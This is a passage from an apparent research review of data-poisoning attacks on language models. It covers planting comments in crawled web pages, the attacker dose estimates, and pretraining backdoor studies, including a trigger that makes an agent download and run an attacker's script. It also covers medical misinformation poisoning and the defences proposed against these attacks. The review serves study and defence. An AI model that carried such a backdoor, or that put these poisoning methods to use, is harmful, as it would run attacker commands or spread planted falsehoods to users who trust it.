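- Rules of thumb remove pages from blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with odd words, too many symbols or too much repetition. Only 28.8% of the pages pass, which leaves about 700.
- A language filter keeps a page if a classifier gives it a probability of more than 65% of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. This time 40.4% pass, or about 280.
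- A quality classifier scores each page, and the page has to reach a threshold that depends on its topic. The share that passes is 47.1%, or about 130 pages.

The filters probably stop fewer of a careful attacker's comments than these figures imply. Many of the pages that fail the language test are presumably not in English, and an attacker who writes in English can avoid posting on those pages.

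A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. Of the planted comments, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of the comments they replaced. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the comments over several rounds, using the results of each round to improve the next, but this did not significantly increase the share that passed. This may be because passing depends mostly on the rest of the page, which the attacker didn't write.

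The paper compares this 0.13% of Common Crawl with Wikipedia's smaller share of Dolma 3, 0.067%. (Its introduction gives 0.15%, but the three factors multiply to 0.13%.) An attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the crawl that has comments. Also, the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of what remained after filtering. The poisoned share of the remaining documents would be higher than 0.13%, but a 37.5-word comment is only a small part of most pages, so the poisoned share of the text would be much lower.

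These measurements cover one public pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl different pages, revisit them more or less often and filter them by other rules, and outsiders can't check. The simulation also assumes that every comment gets past the site's spam filter and stays online until a crawler visits. The researchers successfully posted comments on WordPress, the most common comment platform, but they used their own installation with default settings. Real sites may have protections that don't show up in a stored page.

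### Why advertisements fail

An attacker could also try to buy advertising space on other people's pages. Advertising networks fill slots on millions of sites automatically, and the site owners don't approve each advertisement. The researchers examined more than a million of these slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements. The slots are empty in Common Crawl because it stores a page as the server sends it, without running scripts, and the network chooses an advertisement only when a browser runs the slot's script.

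Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but about 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers shield from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text. The researchers read this text and found search suggestions generated by Google and stray code, but nothing written by an advertiser.

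This rules out automatic advertisements as a way to plant text, at least for crawlers that work like these. The study left out sponsored articles, which site owners publish as part of their own pages. The seller of the Tarnwick water filter could still pay a home improvement site to publish an article that repeats the claim about lead.

### Which planted content survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this rewriting affects poison, the researchers planted four kinds of text, each in at least 250 pages that had passed all the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

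False claims of superiority, such as that one car brand is better than another, survived in 65.3% of the pages. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%, and text meant to teach it to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The remaining kind of planted text paired dangerous questions with harmful answers and a trigger. The harmful content survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger in only 6.7%.

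Rewriting therefore seems a reasonable defence against backdoors that depend on an unusual string of characters. It does much less against plain falsehoods, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The Tarnwick claim, for example, would probably survive rewriting.

### How many comments an attacker needs

*Computational Propaganda* combines its estimate with the finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. If each randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of carrying a comment into the training set, the attacker has to try

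250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

This estimate is too high in one respect, because it includes the 96.6% of random pages that have no comments, which a sensible attacker would skip. On pages with comments, the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. In a separate sample, roughly 23% of pages with comments allowed people to post without an account. An attacker who used only those would need the same 6,300 pages but would have to search longer to find them. Moderators and spam filters would raise the number, but nobody has measured by how much.

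The figure of 190,000 is far too low in another respect. The 250 documents come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), where they averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% as many. When Souly and colleagues used 100 documents, the attack failed, even though those documents contained about 168,000 tokens, 13 times as many as 250 comments.

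To match 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to survive:

| | 250 surviving comments | 8,400 surviving comments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens planted | 12,500 | 420,000 |
| Random pages to try | 190,000 | 6.5 million |
| Pages with comments to try | 6,300 | 210,000 |

Which column is more accurate depends on whether a model responds to the number of poisoned documents or to the amount of poisoned text. The experiment can't settle this, because all its documents were longer than a comment. Those documents, which were mostly gibberish, also taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and a model may need less text to learn a short claim about a product. Still, the estimate of 190,000 pages assumes that 250 comments are enough to change a model, which nobody has shown.

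### Whether planted comments change a model

The researchers also trained models on this kind of text, but set the amount as a share of all tokens rather than as a number of comments. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

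They pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text from Dolma 3, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave each model poison-free instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. They tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison preferred the attacker's company in 51% to 57% of cases. The table shows the increase caused by the poison, in percentage points.

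| Weights | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

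The poison clearly worked before tuning. At the lowest rate, it seems to work better on larger models, but these also received more of it. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so at the same rate, the largest model received 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Comparing models that received similar amounts is fairer. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% each trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

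Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two was at most 3.3 points, which could be chance, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

The effect also depended on the poison's format. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The researchers also tried plain text without any labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment. At the highest poisoning rate, this text shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning, but the effect was gone after tuning (−0.3 points). For the largest model, that rate amounts to 52 million tokens, or about a million comments, which is more than most attackers could manage.

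These results are reassuring about chatbots, since users normally talk to post-trained models. But the largest model tested was very small by current standards, and the researchers tried only one tuning recipe. They measured which of two prepared answers a model gave a higher probability, not what it would write if somebody asked for advice. All six companies are famous, so the experiments don't show whether tuning would remove a claim about an obscure product like the Tarnwick.

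### Proposed countermeasures

*Computational Propaganda* suggests several defences but tests none. Developers could remove comments before they extract the text, or put them through a stricter filter than the rest of the page. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

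Removing all comments would be the most thorough of these options, and it would also block backdoors planted through comments. But it would discard honest discussion, which some developers value enough to collect on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did with Reddit. Comparing crawls would keep older comments, but an attacker willing to wait could get past it.

Website owners can help prevent poisoning by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and moderating repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do so, because spam annoys their readers. Of the pages with comments, 85% used WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach many of them at once. The researchers expect smaller languages to be the hardest to protect, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is available.

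## Pretraining experiments with hidden triggers

The product preferences in *Computational Propaganda* applied to every conversation, and tuning removed most of the effect. Post-training may be less likely to correct a backdoor, because a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. In three studies since 2024, researchers have planted backdoors by pretraining models from scratch on partly poisoned text. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three, so the studies are not independent checks on one another.

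### How a model learns a trigger

A typical poisoned document begins with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then the behaviour the attacker wants, such as gibberish. Predicting gibberish after the trigger lowers the model's loss on the poisoned documents, but predicting it anywhere else would raise the loss on the far more numerous ordinary documents. Training therefore leads the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything extra to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

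A very simplified model with two weights, a and b, shows why a few documents may be enough. Let the probability of gibberish be

P = σ(a + b·t)

where t is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With the usual loss, each document contributes (P − z)·t to the gradient for b, where z is 1 if the document continues with gibberish and 0 if it continues normally. Clean documents have t = 0 and contribute nothing, however many there are. Only the poisoned documents change b.

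Training on more documents without gibberish lowers a, so b has to rise further to compensate. But a falls only with the logarithm of the amount of clean text. With training steps of constant size, ten times as much clean text lowers a by about 2.3. In real networks, though, the weights that respond to a trigger also help with other predictions, so training on clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor.

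As with false preference labels, the attacker does best where there are no honest examples, because any honest document that contains the trigger has t = 1 and z = 0, which lowers b.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Standard tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor hardly changes a model's scores on them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights and compared it with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The scores differed by at most one percentage point, and the backdoored model did better about as often as it did worse.

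Guessing the trigger is hardly practical. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the behaviour too, which can help a tester a little. But further training on clean text soon made the model respond more precisely to the real trigger, so a backdoor planted early in training is harder to find.

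### Which behaviours outlast post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested which planted behaviours remain after a model is trained into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, using the recipe for OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. Of those tokens, 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. The work is two years old and the models were small, but both later studies build on it.

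The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An attacker wouldn't know which chat format the developer was going to use, so the researchers wrote the poison in five other formats. In post-training, the models learned first from example answers, including safe replies to harmful requests, and then from preference pairs. The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models.

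| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt repeated, best of ten tries | More than a handwritten attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | No consistent difference from clean models |
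| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Which of two prepared answers the model finds more probable | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case a separate one. A value above 100 means the average token had a probability of less than 1%. Repeating the prompt can expose a company's confidential instructions or a user's private data.

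The backdoor for harmful requests failed, but when the trigger followed such a request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which the clean models did not. Safety training may have overwritten the harmful answers, or the models may have been too weak to write coherent ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which requires a much stronger form of access.

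The shift in preferences is harder to reconcile with *Computational Propaganda*, where little of the poison's effect remained after tuning. Zhang and colleagues used at most 2 million tokens of poison per comparison, while the largest model in *Computational Propaganda* received at least 17 million. But Zhang and colleagues could detect smaller shifts because they had 500 test questions about products and 500 about facts, compared with 60 in total in *Computational Propaganda*. The two studies also tuned their models differently.

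Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, which was the most effective. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. A rate of 0.0001% had no clear effect.

They thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data by editing Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's data and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives almost 0.3%. The same calculation with Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's documents gives about 0.004%. Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 6 trillion tokens would also require 6 billion poisoned tokens.

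### 250 documents at every size

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given poison rate always meant the same amount of poison. Their experiments therefore couldn't show whether the rate or the amount mattered. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two in October 2025.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to get the most out of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

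The planted behaviour was again gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an average increase of more than 50 as success, since the text was then noticeably worse. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest, a 43-fold difference. If the poison rate had determined success, an attack on the 13-billion-weight model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the rate in the smallest model when trained on its standard amount of data.

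Souly and colleagues call the required number of documents "near-constant", which is appropriately cautious. They tested only three numbers, so the minimum could rise from 110 to 240 between the smallest and the largest model without changing any of these results. But a large increase is less likely because the backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents.

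### Changing the mixture and the order

The researchers also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from during its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% and found that attack success rates were similar for models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

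Training processes the data in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. This should rarely hinder a real attacker, because a few hundred documents scattered among billions will seldom be in the same batch.

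The amount of clean text before the poison made little difference. The researchers started from three points in Pythia's original training (about a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end) and then used batches of only poisoned examples. In each case, the attack success rate was high after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number an attacker needs may stay constant as the training set grows, but it depends on the behaviour and the training method.

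Training on clean text after the poison had more effect. The attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further clean batches, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They had too few cases to find a general rule.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

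They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to repeat the experiment, and to plant the German backdoor, in their own copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of more than 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. An equation they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times as much data raises the required number of poisoned examples by about a sixth, though they warn that other equations could fit nearly as well.

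Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first in the Llama model's training, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

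Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives post-training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites their work as evidence that it does. They did test whether the German backdoor survives, using German questions with English answers as a substitute for safety training. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. This was an easy case for the defender because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can only train against it by luck, or because safety training already covers the behaviour, as it does for harmful answers.

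Both behaviours planted in pretraining are fairly harmless. Someone who enters the trigger gets a useless answer or one in German. Anthropic's own announcement of the study calls them "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but objects that it doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the largest models a complex behaviour, such as stealing data. The objection is sound, because a model that steals data has to carry out a task correctly in circumstances the attacker can't foresee, whereas a model that produces gibberish only has to stop doing something it can do.

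### A harmful command planted in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors*, from October 2026, partly fills this gap. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one memorised command lets them do new things on the victim's machine long after training.

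The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. They then trained each model to act as an agent, using only clean data: about 150,000 example answers, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 tasks with rewards for correct commands.

One of the two triggers was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path that contains the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally, so an employee there could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request. This trigger worked about as well with paths that were not in the poisoned data (92.0% of requests in the largest model after instruction tuning) as with paths that were (92.2%).

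For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests and let the model attempt each one 32 times. Their main measure counts a request as a success if at least one attempt contains the harmful command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker only has to succeed once. The appendix gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. The table shows both measures for a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training, as averages of three training runs.

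| Weights | Natural trigger, any of 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures together show that the backdoor works on some requests and hardly ever on others. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of activating the backdoor, about 44% of requests would activate it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Repeating a request that doesn't activate the backdoor is therefore less useful to an attacker than the main measure suggests.

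The natural trigger looks much more dangerous than the rare string, but the test requests may explain part of the difference. Requests with the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up, which often involves downloading and running a script. Requests with the rare string were for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installations. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of request for both triggers.

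The control tests were more convincing. Clean models never issued the harmful command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string requests, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

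### Post-training and model size

Post-training made this backdoor more visible. In the largest model, the natural trigger succeeded for 30.2% of requests after pretraining, 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% at the end. The pretrained model had probably already learned to connect the trigger with the command but couldn't act as an agent. Instruction tuning taught it to issue commands, and the clean data didn't train it to avoid that command.

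Across the three studies, post-training seems to remove a behaviour when the training examples directly contradict it. Safety training contains many harmful requests with safe answers, and the backdoor for harmful requests failed. Training on German questions with English answers removed the switch to German. Ordinary instruction tuning contains no such examples for gibberish after a strange string or for a command that follows a company's name. This pattern rests on only a few behaviours, and nobody has tested it directly.

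Success rose with model size, and *Agentic Backdoors* predicts that the largest commercial models are at least as vulnerable, which is a long extrapolation from three small models. The results also varied widely between training runs. With the natural trigger, the success rate for the 1.7-billion-weight models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, depending only on random choices such as the order of the data. All the models saw the same amount of text, which gave the smallest 167 tokens per weight and the largest 25, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training length relative to size. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that repeats the prompt, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

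### Stating a rule or showing examples

The documents behind the figures above state a rule. They look like technical manuals, forum answers or notes on software changes, and mention in passing that a certain command belongs with the trigger. The researchers also tried documents that show examples, as Zhang and colleagues had done. In these, a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command.

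Documents with rules worked far better than documents with examples. In the largest model, documents with examples succeeded for only 3.2% of requests with the natural trigger and almost none with the rare string. In single attempts with the natural trigger, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for documents with rules. According to the researchers, examples teach a habit that later training on clean conversations can replace, while rules teach something the model treats as a fact and can use in any format.

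The explanation is plausible, but the documents with rules were also more varied, which may have contributed. They came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the documents with examples, and there were more of them at the same total length. In *Computational Propaganda*, plain text lost all its effect during tuning, while text laid out as a conversation may have kept a little. The two results don't directly conflict, because that plain text consisted of questions and answers about brands rather than statements of a rule.

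The result makes filtering out poison by its format look less promising, because a sentence in what appears to be a software manual is much harder to identify as poison than a chat transcript is.

### Rate against count

The studies report their doses in different units, so the table gives them all in tokens. For each study, it lists the smallest dose that had a clear or measurable effect and the next smaller dose the researchers tried.

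| Study | Planted behaviour | Smallest dose that worked | Share of training tokens | Smaller dose that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, tested after post-training | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | 100,000 tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, tested after pretraining | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% to 0.007% | 168,000 tokens |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | Harmful command, tested after post-training | 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | 50,000 tokens |

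The two earlier studies report fairly similar minimums for gibberish, between 100,000 and 1 million tokens in one and between 168,000 and 420,000 in the other, although they used different measures and tested at different stages.

The result in the third row is weaker than it looks. It comes from a single training run of the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 14 of the 1,000 test requests, and 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. The same number of documents had almost no effect on the smaller models. Even with the natural trigger, succeeding in half of individual attempts took 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the dose that was enough to produce gibberish.

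Five runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers and all three sizes, produced no successes. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents were about eight times as long and planted a simpler behaviour, but it shows that 250 documents are not enough for every attack.

Only Souly and colleagues systematically varied the amount of clean text while keeping the poison the same, so the case that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data depends mostly on their work. *Agentic Backdoors* includes a few runs with training sets of different sizes, but the results are too erratic to settle the question. For example, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion-weight model only 0.8%. The larger model had seen two and a half times as much clean text, so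 its lower figure could reflect a lower poison rate, but each figure comes from one run and the difference could also be chance.

The poison rate probably still matters for other aims. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that how much a rising poison rate worsens a model's predictions of clean text depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. It doesn't measure backdoors. An attacker who wants to damage the whole model has to counteract the effect of all the clean text, whereas no clean text counteracts what the model learns about a rare trigger. False claims fall somewhere in between. The poison rate should matter for a claim about a famous car brand, while a claim about the little-known Tarnwick may behave more like a trigger.

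### Larger models, real filters and commercial post-training

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's mix of 6 trillion tokens is 23 times as large, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant up to that size. Many recent models also go through a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers give extra weight to high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors* leaves open whether poison would survive that stage.

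In all three studies, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, without any filter that might have removed it. Gibberish would be especially likely to be removed. In *Computational Propaganda*, random characters survived rewriting in only 1.2% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 21,000 documents for the gibberish to survive in 250. Documents that state a rule would probably survive rewriting more often, but it might still change the exact wording of the trigger or the command.

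The post-training was also much lighter than a commercial chatbot's. Even *Alignment Pretraining*, also a research project, used about 14 times as many example answers as *Agentic Backdoors* and 16 times as many preference pairs. More clean training could weaken a backdoor, as it did in Pythia, or leave it intact if none of the examples resemble the trigger. The planted command was also a fixed string that the model could memorise. It is unknown whether poison can teach an agent to adapt its attack to each machine, or to hide a different weakness in every program it writes.

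Outside researchers can do little about most of these gaps because they can't afford to train such large models. Repeating the 2025 experiments exactly is even harder, since Souly and colleagues withheld any code and data that might help attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in a large training run, using several different amounts of poisoned data, and check at the end which ones still work.

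## Experiments with offensive, dangerous and false content

Planted text can also make a model more offensive, more dangerous or less accurate for everyone who uses it, without any trigger. Researchers have tested each kind of content since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. A tiny amount of false medical text made models more harmful, whereas about two billion tokens from the abusive forum 4chan made models easier to train out of offensive behaviour afterwards.

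Some of these experiments imitate an attacker. Others test ways for developers to handle bad text that is already on the web. These are also relevant to poisoning, because a malicious contributor could supply the same text.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. For each of ten topics per field, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 5,000 articles that contradicted accepted medical practice, and they kept the other ten topics as controls. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

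The first models had 1.3 billion weights, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of their training tokens. According to the technology site TechSpot, these models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. They trained models with 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens and replaced one million of those tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes them as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The headline of his article, that at this rate "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised", is too strong, because the increase is modest and depends on people's judgement of a few hundred passages.

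Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the poison rate must stay the same, so 20 times as much training data requires 20 times as many articles. If the poison count mattered instead, as it seems to for backdoors, 2,000 articles might be enough. The rate probably matters here because there is so much honest text about vaccines, but the experiments don't settle this.

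The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts The Pile's 22 parts by how easily outsiders could add misinformation to them. It classes seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most mentions of medical topics come from the medical literature database PubMed, which it classes as stable, but a significant share come from Common Crawl. The researchers put the false articles straight into the training batches, so they didn't test whether curation would have removed any. Many would probably have passed, since they read like journal articles.

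Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage, as the poisoned models matched the clean ones on general language tests and medical exam questions. A likely reason is that the exams cover all of medicine and are multiple choice. Few of the 1,273 questions in one exam can concern the poisoned topics, and a model that picks the right option may still write something harmful when it has no options to choose from.

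Three attempts to repair the models also failed to reduce harmful output significantly: adding an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplying a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, this is weak evidence about chatbots because the models had not learned to follow instructions.

### Screening answers against known facts

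Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that each link two concepts by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. The graph contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships. GPT-4 first breaks the model's answer into statements of the same form. A smaller model then matches each statement to the nearest entries in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain the relationship, the method flags the statement as potentially harmful. A separate step handles negations, because the matching tends to confuse "does not treat" with "may treat".

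The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures combine into an F1 score of 85.7%. (F1 is an average of the two that falls sharply if either is low.)

The score looks less impressive in the light of another published figure, an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 8.1% of those, and for every 100 it caught, it wrongly flagged about 24.5 harmless ones. Since 21.9% of all its decisions were wrong,

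0.081h + 0.245 × 0.919h ≈ 0.219

which gives h ≈ 0.71. With so few harmless passages in the test, the wrongly flagged ones amount to about 56% of them. Simply flagging every passage would have produced an F1 score of about 83%.

Harmful passages should be much rarer in a real chatbot's output. If one medical answer in ten were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 85% of the warnings would be false alarms. Part of the problem seems to be how GPT-4 extracts statements. With manual extraction, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 22% for harmless passages. The method also flags any true statement that the graph lacks. A hospital might accept many false alarms in exchange for catching most errors, but the method only works in fields that have a good knowledge graph.

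### A false answer and the decisions based on it

Medical reviewers judged what the models wrote. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) also examined what happens when somebody uses a poisoned model's answers to make a decision. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, on text that included, for each of several countries, 1,000 statements naming the wrong capital. They trained control models on the same text with the right capitals.

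When asked directly, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program is given eight cities and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each naming four cities and asking whether the country's capital is one of them. The program then picks the city that best fits the answers. The table shows four of the eight models.

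| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in game, control | False capital chosen in game, poisoned | Right choices, control | Right choices, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

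The false capital won much less often than the direct answers would suggest. This is partly because the game's program can correct any single wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. Poisoning also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the planted claim. Gemma's share of right choices fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the additional errors were other cities.

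Even a model that answered a direct question correctly could still be influenced by the false statements when making a decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. When Tian and Rizoiu later trained models on the true facts, this corrected the direct answers but not the decisions. Similarly, a chatbot might deny that the Tarnwick filter removes lead and still list it among filters for homes with lead pipes.

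In a related experiment, one of the larger models scored 0.31 points lower on MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions, after training on false capitals than after truthful training. That difference could easily be chance. The result supports Alber and colleagues' finding that broad benchmarks miss narrow falsehoods.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to detoxify

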